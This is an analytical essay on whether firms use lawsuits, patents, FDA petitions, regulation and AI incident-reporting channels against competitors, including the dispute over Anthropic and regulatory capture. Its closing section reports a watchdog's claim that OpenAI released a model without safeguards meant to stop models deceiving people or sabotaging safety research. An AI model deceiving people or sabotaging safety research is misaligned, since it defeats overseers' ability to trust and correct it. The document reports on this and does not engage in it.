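A company that sues a competitor over a patent risks a countersuit, since the competitor probably has patents too. A non-practicing entity doesn't face this risk, because it makes no products that could infringe. Suppose Corvane owns a patent on filtering background noise. It could sell the patent to a firm that specializes in suing, and that firm could sue Corvane's competitor Larkfield while Corvane stays out of court. Lawyers call this patent privateering, after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack their enemies.

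In *Patent Privateering*, Kim, Valentine and colleagues (2025) examined US patent sales from 2003 to 2021 for signs that companies sold patents to non-practicing entities so that the buyers would use them against the sellers' competitors. They scored each company's incentive to do this, which was high if its competitors held many similar patents and often countersued. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this score was associated with a 4.14% increase in the number of patents sold to non-practicing entities. Within three years of a sale, the buyers were significantly more likely to use the patents against the seller's competitors.

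A patent's buyer might sue the seller's competitors anyway, because they work in the same field. Kim and colleagues checked this by pairing each patent with a similar one that a different company had sold to the same buyer. Buyers still targeted the original seller's competitors more than the pairing would predict. The link between incentive and sales held only where the seller and buyer dealt with each other repeatedly. It was also concentrated among large companies with plenty of money, which weakens the argument that patent trolls mainly help small companies against big ones. After the sales, competitors filed fewer patents in the same areas.

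This is the most direct statistical evidence here that companies use other people's lawsuits against competitors. But the sale contracts are usually secret, so Kim and colleagues had to infer the companies' purpose from what happened later. The 4.14% effect is also small, and most patents that companies sell to non-practicing entities are probably sold for ordinary reasons, such as raising cash.

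### Safety petitions against cheaper drugs

US drug regulation has a closer parallel to a company reporting a competitor's AI model as unsafe. Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a concern about a drug. The FDA created the process in the 1970s so that ordinary people could take part in its decisions. Makers of brand-name drugs now use it to object to cheaper generic versions of their products while the FDA is deciding whether to approve them. The companies typically ask for more tests or question whether the body absorbs the generic at the same rate as the original.

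Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, read the petitions filed between 2000 and 2012 and found 249 that could have delayed a generic drug. These made up 14% of all petitions to the FDA, including those about food and tobacco, and the share reached 20% in some years. The number of petitions by competitors had roughly doubled since 2003. The researchers matched each petition with the generic application it was most likely to affect, usually the first one filed, and found that more petitions arrived in the last six months before approval than in any other period.

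The FDA denied 92% of the citizen petitions that companies filed against pending generics between 2011 and 2015, according to Carrier (2018), *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse*. It denied 98% of those filed within six months of the date when a patent or other legal protection expired. Bayer filed one the day before its patent on a contraceptive device expired. Even a granted petition may change nothing, since the FDA sometimes grants requests for testing that it already requires.

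A petition can be profitable even if it has almost no chance of success, because the company benefits from delaying competition. A drug that earns $1 billion a year brings in about $83 million a month. A 5% chance of one more month without competition would be worth up to about $4 million, before the cost of the petition. In this case, *p* in the earlier formula is the chance of a delay, whatever the FDA decides about the science.

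This research is weakest on whether the petitions cause much delay. The FDA reported only ten delayed approvals between 2008 and 2015, and on its *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* page it corrected an earlier report to say that there were none in fiscal year 2017. Carrier objects that the FDA counts no delay if it answers a petition by the legal deadline, which was 180 days and later 150. FDA staff may still have spent those months on the petition instead of the generic. Feldman and colleagues measured only the *potential* for delay and deliberately did not judge whether each petition was legitimate.

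The timing is also hard to interpret. The FDA often announces its answer to a petition on the same day it approves the generic. If its staff hold back a generic that is otherwise ready until they have dealt with the petition, approval will come within about six months of the filing. In that case, some of the late petitions would be evidence of real delay, not of companies guessing when approval was near. Some companies may file late simply because they learn of problems late, but nothing forces a company to wait. One maker of a blood-clot drug petitioned about generics two quarters before anyone had applied to sell one.

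If Corvane complained to a regulator about Larkfield's speech model, the regulator would be in a similar position. Corvane would know the technology well enough to raise a plausible problem, and the regulator would worry about dismissing a warning that later proved right.

A competitor's petition can delay a generic drug because the FDA must approve the drug before anyone can sell it. US law doesn't generally require approval before a company releases an AI model. The FDA must also answer every petition, while California's Office of Emergency Services can ignore a report from the public. Complaints about AI models would help an incumbent much more if the law required a license before release.

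### Why it is hard to punish a sham claim

A company harmed by such a petition might sue under antitrust law, which forbids certain ways of suppressing competition. But the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and the Supreme Court has kept antitrust law from interfering with it. In the 1961 case *Noerr*, truckers sued a group of railroads that had paid for a deceptive publicity campaign to win laws that would hurt trucking. The railroads won, even though their only aim was to harm the truckers. The Court applied the rule to lobbying officials in *Pennington* (1965) and to lawsuits and agency complaints in 1972. Under this Noerr-Pennington doctrine, Corvane could lobby for the $2 million audit law solely to ruin Larkfield without breaking antitrust law.

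The exception is for a "sham". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that it can apply to FDA petitions. The Supreme Court defined a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993). The case began when film studios sued a resort operator that rented videodiscs to its guests, claiming that this infringed their copyright. The operator answered with an antitrust claim, calling the suit a sham. The studios lost the copyright case, but the Supreme Court ruled that their suit was no sham because they had had reasonable grounds to bring it. Its test has two parts:

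1. The suit must be "objectively baseless", meaning that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. Only if it is baseless does a court consider motive, and ask whether the plaintiff was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, not through its result.

The question about motive is close to the definition of a strategic claim, but courts never reach it for most such claims, because one arguable point is enough to pass the first part of the test. If Larkfield found an email in which a Corvane manager wrote, "We'll lose, but it will cost them the hospital contract," the email would not matter unless Larkfield first showed that the case was hopeless. A winning suit can never be a sham. Even after proving a sham, Larkfield would have to prove the rest of an antitrust violation, including harm to competition in the market, and pay lawyers throughout.

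Safety complaints are particularly hard to call baseless, because a scientist can nearly always ask for one more test. Carrier describes the same difficulty at the FDA. Since a 2007 reform, the agency has been able to immediately reject a petition that was filed mainly to cause delay and raises no valid issue, but it had never done so when Carrier was writing. Its staff can't tell a company's motive from a document about drug safety, and they are reluctant to call a concern invalid after a quick look.

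Plaintiffs can get around the test by challenging a whole series of filings. Several federal appeals courts then ask whether the company filed without caring if its claims had merit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had what looked like a good case for this approach when it sued ViroPharma in 2017. It alleged that the company had sent the FDA 24 petitions and 22 other filings about a single drug for a dangerous gut infection, delaying generics at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. But the case was dismissed, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2019, because the FTC had sued about five years after the conduct ended and the law it used covered only current or imminent violations. The question of whether the petitions were a sham never went to trial.

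The strict test also protects people with less money than ViroPharma. Under a looser test, a large AI company could threaten antitrust suits against small competitors that had reported real safety problems, and demand their emails to look for bad motives. The Supreme Court left open how far the doctrine protects deliberate lies, so an invented injury might be easier to punish than a weak scientific argument.

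### Thomson Reuters and ROSS

Some suits against competitors succeed because the claim has merit. The startup ROSS Intelligence built an AI search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. Its main competitor was Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each opinion.

According to the Third Circuit's *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), ROSS trained its system on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor, LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and several passages from opinions, rated by how well they answered it. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to make the questions. ROSS had first asked Thomson Reuters for a license, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS advertised its product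 as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020. That December, ROSS announced it would close, saying the suit had made it impossible to raise money. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, at first left most of the copyright dispute to a jury, but he changed his mind and ruled in February 2025 that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. This was the first US decision on fair use in a case about AI, according to Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025).

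On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling. ROSS had argued that Thomson Reuters was trying to "squelch" new technology, but the judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". They held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS's use was not fair use because it served a very similar purpose and ROSS wanted to compete directly. The amount of any damages remains undecided.

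Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. A headnote often closely follows the language of the opinion it summarizes, so there may be few other ways to write it. But four judges agreed that Thomson Reuters should win, so the suit was not baseless.

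As with Energy Transfer's verdict against Greenpeace, Thomson Reuters's win doesn't show why it sued. It may have wanted only to protect its editors' work, which ROSS had used without permission. It may also have expected a lawsuit to drive a small competitor out of business, and ROSS was gone more than four years before any court ruled against it. A company with either aim would have filed the same complaint. The refusal to license shows that competition mattered to Thomson Reuters, but copyright owners are generally free to turn down competitors, and a company can want to keep a rival from using its work without wanting to ruin it with legal bills.

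Motive is even harder to infer in copyright cases because fair use depends partly on harm to the owner's market. When a newcomer competes more directly, the incumbent has a stronger legal case and also gains more if the newcomer fails. The Third Circuit ruled in April 2026 that UpCodes, a website that republishes building codes, was probably making fair use of a standards organization's text. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the organization had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its customers.

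The suit could have closed ROSS even if the company had won. Similar arguments are likely over accusations of distillation, where the accuser and the accused usually sell competing models.

### Patents on marking AI output

AI labeling laws could give patent owners new leverage. A company that receives a patent demand over an optional feature can remove the feature, but one that must by law watermark its output has to pay, fight the patent or find another way to mark the output. The patent owner could base its price on what leaving the market would cost the company, which may be much more than the invention is worth.

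The danger depends on how many other methods are available. A developer can switch methods if the law requires a detectable mark without naming a technique, but a law or official standard that required one method would make any patent on it very valuable. Some methods are already available for others to use. Google released SynthID Text, its watermark for AI-written text, under the Apache 2.0 license, which includes free use of Google's patents covering the code. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, lets anyone use its standard for "content credentials", signed records of where a file came from.

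Such offers bind only the companies that make them. Digimarc, an American company that has worked on watermarks since the 1990s, holds hundreds of patents in the field. A non-practicing entity could buy patents from other owners. US patents normally expire 20 years after the application, so the earliest watermarking patents have expired, but newer ones on marking AI output could last into the 2040s.

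It is unclear whether any patent owner has yet demanded money from a company for marking AI output as the law requires. A lawsuit would appear in court records, but many demands begin as private letters. Cohen and colleagues found no comprehensive data on such letters, and a small developer that paid to avoid a suit would have little reason to publicize the payment.

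## Do large firms gain from the cost of complying with AI rules?

A safety rule can hurt a large firm's rivals without anyone suing or reporting them. In the invented market, a law requiring a $2 million yearly audit drove Larkfield out of business, but Corvane was already paying for one. Some investors and officials say Anthropic wants real AI laws to have this effect.

### The charge against Anthropic

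On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to an essay in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Clark called the attack "perplexing".

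*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a fuller version of this argument, which Sacks gave in August 2026. In his account, Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and startups and open-source models disappear. Sacks also warned that a regulatory agency would make AI models wait in long queues for approval. Such queues would give an incumbent the same opportunity that drug companies have at the FDA.

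Some critics have less obvious motives. Joe Lonsdale, who has invested in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, warned that rules promoted by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Some people who want regulation also worry about who will write it. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

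Safety rules may be especially hard on developers of open-weight models, who give their models away and so may have little income to pay for safety tests. They also can't recall a copy that someone has downloaded. If a law required every developer to be able to shut its model down, Anthropic could comply by switching off its own servers, but an open-weight developer couldn't comply. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic didn't sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

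### Anthropic's answer

A week after Sacks's first post, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that hurting startups made no sense for a company that sells to tens of thousands of them.

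The exemption is a good answer to the accusation about SB 53. The point about customers is weaker, because it covers startups that buy Claude but not those that build competing models. A startup that switches to a free open-weight model stops paying Anthropic.

In July 2026 Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would protect American labs such as Anthropic from competition, but wrote that this had never been his goal and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A crackdown on distillation would also help Anthropic commercially, because competitors would find it harder to train on Claude's outputs. That doesn't make it a bad policy, but Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence of the company's motives.

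In August, Amodei added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. He thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because training and running powerful models takes so much computation.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

People who expect AI rules to favor large firms often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies handle personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

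Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that websites use for services such as advertising, visitor statistics and video. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before the law took effect and repeatedly until the end of 2018, using a connection that appeared to be in France. They could count the suppliers because a browser contacts them when it loads a page.

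One week after the law took effect, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of about 15%. Sites mostly dropped smaller ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competing one, then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9% of the time.

To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues added up the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. Ten equal firms would score 1,000 on this index, and a monopoly would score 10,000. The score for the whole industry rose 17%, from 146 to 171, which is still low. In advertising it rose 25%, from 348 to 436.

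Most of this effect faded. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration were back to where they had started. Advertising was the exception, with 6% fewer suppliers per site and 6% more concentration than before the law. Regulators had criticized that part of the industry most, but they did not fine it until the end of 2020. The websites may have relaxed once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law.

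The study has no control group, because the GDPR also affected sites outside Europe. It has only one scan from before the law, and the use of suppliers had been growing by about 6% a year, so even after use returned to its old level, it may have been lower than it would have been without the law. The drop in the first week is much easier to attribute to the law, since three-quarters of it happened within days of the deadline.

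The other well-known study, *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), suggests more lasting damage. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available fell by almost a million, or 32%, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. New arrivals fell by 47% and were still low in 2020.

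The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The drop in new apps matters more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the law kept out apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the loss would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by about a third, but that figure depends on a model of how easily people substitute one app for another and leaves out any benefit of better privacy.

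Critics of the study attribute the loss of apps to Google, which was removing low-quality apps from its store at around the same time. Janßen and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that Google's main policy changes came long before or long after the law. However, they had trouble finding apps that the law didn't affect. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in six non-EU countries, including India, Japan and Russia, that the researchers chose for their different cultures or languages. Similar losses inside and outside the EU could mean that either the law or Google's removals affected developers worldwide. The fall in new apps is stronger evidence of the law's effect, because it also happened in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control.

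In the researchers' survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. This supports the idea that compliance costs deter small developers, but it doesn't show that large developers gained. Janßen and colleagues didn't measure market concentration. They found that apps launched after the law had more users each, but their figures for the increase are inconsistent: the text gives 48.9% in one place and about a quarter in another, and the table implies 63%.

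### Whom the AI laws cover

The GDPR applies to a one-person app business as well as to Google. SB 53 applies only to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Developer | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over $500 million | Duties under SB 53 |
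|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | No | No | None |
| Large company that only adapts other firms' models | No | Yes | None |
| Well-funded startup with a frontier model | Yes | No | Short public report on each new model; incident reports |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | The same, plus a published safety framework and risk summaries for the state |

The computing threshold alone excludes nearly everyone. Nvidia's H100 chip, a common choice for training in 2024, performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in a widely used number format. At 40% of that speed, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips are cheaper per operation, so more companies will cross the computing threshold, but the revenue threshold will still exempt small companies from most of the compliance work.

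New York's RAISE Act ended up with similar thresholds. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, but the governor negotiated a change to $500 million in revenue. This helps newcomers that have raised a lot of money but sold little, whereas a company trying to keep newcomers out would want the opposite. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, also uses the $500 million figure.

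Published estimates of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs a developer are hard to find. If a law of this kind required Corvane's $2 million audit, the audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.03% for Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year when Amodei replied to Sacks. The smaller company would pay a larger share of its revenue, but probably not enough to ruin it.

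The EU AI Act is more like the GDPR, because its rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices apply to companies of every size, with some simplifications for small ones. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a suitable quality-management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to run it. That yearly cost is 3.6% of revenue for a company that sells €2 million a year, and about 0.004% for one that sells €2 billion.

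So Sacks's charge doesn't fit SB 53 well. The law puts its direct costs on Anthropic and its largest competitors and exempts nearly all startups. But an exemption may not fully protect a small firm. Websites dropped small suppliers after the GDPR, apparently in part because well-known suppliers looked legally safer. A hospital choosing between Corvane and Larkfield might similarly ask for a published safety framework, which Corvane has and Larkfield never had to write.

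Future rules may also use different thresholds. Amodei's July proposal would base mandatory testing on what a model can do and does not mention revenue, so a small company that released a very capable open-weight model might have to pay for the tests.

### What large firms asked for

People who follow AI lobbying should have noticed if large AI companies were mainly seeking strict rules to keep others out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* drew on 17 interviews from January and February 2024, and only three discussed companies' use of AI policy to affect competition. One of those three experts thought that affecting competition wasn't yet a goal, because the companies had not commercialized their products. Another said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". A $2 million audit would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion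 run.

A former congressional staffer described a subtler strategy, in which a large company tries to turn its existing practices into law. The company has nothing new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up. This could apply to SB 53, since Anthropic had published a safety policy in 2023, two years before the law required one. But OpenAI and Google had published theirs by 2024, so the law did little to disadvantage them.

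More interviewees worried about companies weakening the rules. One gave the example of companies lobbying to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. According to the paper, many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

The interviews have clear limits. The researchers found experts partly through people they knew, and interviewed nobody then working at a company that develops general-purpose AI. The experts were giving opinions about a mostly secret process, and they gave them before the state laws passed. One argument no longer holds because Anthropic now has a large business to protect. Kahn's newsletter put its annual revenue rate at $65 billion in August 2026.

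News coverage shows a similar pattern. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab, who counted 249 cases of corporate influence, also recorded the arguments that companies and governments used. The most common included "regulation stifles innovation", complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest. People generally use these arguments to oppose rules.

These results can't show how often companies lobby for strict rules, though. Of the 100 articles, 75 came from Reuters, and the researchers had used the other 25 to test their categories. Some of the 249 cases don't involve lobbying, because one of the largest categories covers companies breaking or stretching laws such as those on copyright and privacy. AIAL says the study does not measure how much capture occurs. Companies that denounce red tape would also make the news more often than those that quietly ask for a threshold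 that helps them.

In 2026, OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules that would override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal described this override in far more detail than how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's system for aircraft.

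In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. It would have overridden some state laws and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model. Some critics said the draft made it too hard for the department to block a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, that the draft's risk thresholds came directly from California law, and that the company would revise the draft's language on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejected this defense. He objected that the government would have to win in court before it could stop a model, and that Anthropic seemed to be putting its business interests first.

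Sacks and Mowshowitz both think Anthropic's position on regulation is selfish, though Sacks thinks it wants too much and Mowshowitz thinks it asked for too little. Criticism from both sides doesn't make Anthropic right, but the draft is hard to reconcile with a plan to shut out competitors, since a company with that plan would want models to be easy to block.

Anthropic's earlier record is also mixed. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then endorsed the weaker SB 53. Lansing leaves out that Anthropic had asked for changes to SB 1047, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

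### The accusation as a way to block rules

Companies and investors who would rather have no rules can also gain from warning about regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* questioned the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they seemed to serve the accusers' interests. Its examples included statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Many voters distrust large companies, so an opponent of regulation may persuade more of them by saying a bill helps big business than by saying it costs investors money.

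Sacks is a venture capitalist, so he is open to the same suspicion, but a person's financial interest doesn't show that their claims are false. If it did, it would also discredit Amodei. Lonsdale's warning deserves somewhat more weight than most, because he would presumably profit if rules protected Anthropic.

Political spending can't settle the argument either. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor AI rules (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). A rival group linked to OpenAI attacked Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, and he lost his primary for Congress. Anthropic would spend this money whether it sincerely feared AI or wanted to burden its competitors.

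The letters and proposed amendments that companies send to legislators would be better evidence. Lobbying disclosures report how much a company spent and on which bills, but usually not the wording it wanted. Amodei's claim about the $500 million exemption would be easy to check if Anthropic published its dated proposal and the threshold it first suggested. The capture account would be stronger if a company had privately asked for a lower threshold than it defended in public, or had tried to remove an exemption for open-weight models. It would be weaker if the company had pushed for duties that forced it to change its own plans, such as a test that delayed one of its releases.

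The market could also provide evidence. Researchers studying the GDPR had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison, but the AI laws create some by exempting developers with under $500 million in revenue. Only a few companies are near that threshold, so researchers would have to study them individually rather than statistically. They could check whether a developer held back sales or a training run to stay exempt, and whether customers left exempt developers for ones with published safety frameworks. SB 53 has applied for less than a year and New York's law is not yet in force, so any effects may take a while to appear.

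## Incident reports and complaints under the new AI laws

A company that can't get a law written in its favor may still gain by complaining to officials under existing laws. California, New York and the European Union have each created ways to report a dangerous AI model or a developer that has broken the rules.

| Channel | Who can use it | What the sender provides | Can the sender stay anonymous? |
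|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers must report; any member of the public may | Four short items about the incident | The law doesn't ask for a name |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers must report within 72 hours | Little more than a date and a summary | No |
| EU, Article 85 complaint | Any person or company | Country and detailed description | No |
| EU, Article 89 complaint | Companies whose products contain a general-purpose model | Facts, the rules broken and reasons | No |
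| EU, Article 90 alert | A panel of independent scientists | Facts and reasons for concern | No |
| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | A report, with documents if available | Yes |

None of these channels takes a model off the market automatically, and a regulator can check a complaint before acting on it without risking liability, as a host might by delaying action on a copyright notice. If the regulator acts on a mistaken complaint, the accused company must pay for lawyers and staff time to respond.

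### The state channels

SB 53 requires the state to collect only four things in a report, according to the copy of the law on CounselStack, a legal research site: the date, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as critical, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law's reporting section sets no penalty for members of the public who lie. A Corvane manager could invent the patient who received the wrong drug dose and send the report in ten minutes.

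The report would probably do little harm to Larkfield. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to read it, and LawAI notes that the office lacks clear powers to make companies change what they do. The office may pass reports to other agencies, the governor or the federal government, so a false report could still reach someone with more power. Reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so Corvane can't use that law to read what Larkfield has told the state. The exemption also covers reports from the public, so Larkfield might never learn that someone had accused it.

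A false report would be more useful to the person who filed it if officials could act on it quickly. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, describes recommendations the state published in November that would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. If they become law, the state will have to decide how thoroughly to check a report before ordering a shutdown based on it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape California's system for years.

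New York's RAISE Act will use the same definition of a reportable incident as California's law but set a shorter deadline. Officials will hear about incidents sooner, but from companies that may not yet know what went wrong. California also lets developers amend a report later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the RAISE Act, unlike most similar laws, has no whistleblower protections of its own, although New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report dangers to public health.

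### The European channels

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain about an AI system. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces much of the Act, handles systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others, so Corvane would probably have to send a complaint about Larkfield's speech product to one of them.

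*EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), by the law firm Steptoe, notes that a complainant doesn't seem to need a personal stake or to have suffered damage, so a company could use the right to complain against its competitors. This prediction predates the AI Office's complaint form, and no public example seems to have confirmed it yet.

The European Commission requires complainants to give their names and contact details. That should deter people like the T-shirt sellers whom Google accused of sending copyright notices from 65 accounts, but it won't deter Corvane if its complaint is plausible. Corvane could also ask a friendly customer or trade association to file the complaint, much as companies sell patents to firms that will sue their rivals.

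Article 89 of the EU AI Act lets "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems using general-purpose models, complain that a model's maker has broken its duties on, for example, documentation, copyright, security or risk assessment. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) tells them to email a signed form that explains why they qualify and gives officials enough information to assess the claim.

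Competitors, as well as dissatisfied customers, may be able to use the right to complain that Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives downstream providers. The Act's definition of a downstream provider includes a company that builds a product on its own model, and Article 89 doesn't state that the complainant must use the accused company's model. A large developer with its own chatbot could therefore argue that it can complain about any other developer. Even if the AI Office rejected that argument, the developer could build a small product on its rival's model and complain as a customer.

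A company's real customers risk more by complaining about it than its rivals do. The trade publication PPC Land notes that a company complaining about its supplier does so under its own name. The Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing the case, and the accused company can inspect it to prepare a defense. A startup that depends on one model might stay quiet for this reason, while a large rival that buys nothing from the accused company does not have this worry.

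Under Article 90, a panel of scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the Act's riskiest class. Panel members must be independent of AI developers, so Corvane couldn't send an alert itself, but it could offer a member its test results. An expert would then have to accept a misleading test before it reached the regulator, which makes this channel the hardest of the six for a competitor to exploit.

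The whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports, but only from people with a professional connection to an AI company. Officials can ask them follow-up questions through a secure inbox, which lets honest insiders add details and makes it harder to keep up a lie. Corvane's staff wouldn't normally qualify, though an engineer who had recently left Larkfield for Corvane might.

### What a competitor could gain

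For an accuser, the most valuable result of a complaint would be an investigation. PPC Land reports that the AI Office can inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue, and calls a complaint "the cheapest way to start a process that expensive." Even a demand for documents costs the target money, so an accuser can profit without expecting to win, as with the drug companies' petitions to the FDA.

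Publicity is easier to get. Corvane could tell the hospital that Larkfield faces a regulatory complaint, and the statement would be true as soon as Corvane filed one. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but this doesn't appear to stop complainants from announcing them.

A complainant is least likely to gain confidential information about the target, because officials have to protect trade secrets and complainants have no general right to read the other company's documents. This secrecy will also make abuse harder to study. Urban and colleagues could check takedown notices because Google had given copies to a public archive, but nobody outside government can check incident reports in California or complaints in Brussels that way.

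A case from cybersecurity shows how a disclosure duty can be exploited. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, an American company that makes software for lenders. The gang then posted what it said was its complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, accusing MeridianLink of failing to disclose the theft within four business days. The rule it cited had not yet taken effect, so the complaint was legally worthless, but it got press coverage around the world and put more pressure on the company to pay.

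Companies can also go to officials outside these channels, as Amazon did in 2026 when it reported to the US government.

### The Midas Project's accusations

The first known attempt to use SB 53 against a company came from The Midas Project, the one-employee watchdog that OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before. In February 2026 the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

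SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with a "high" cybersecurity risk, to prevent behavior such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards.

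OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for independent work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had also subpoenaed, read the documents and didn't think they were ambiguous.

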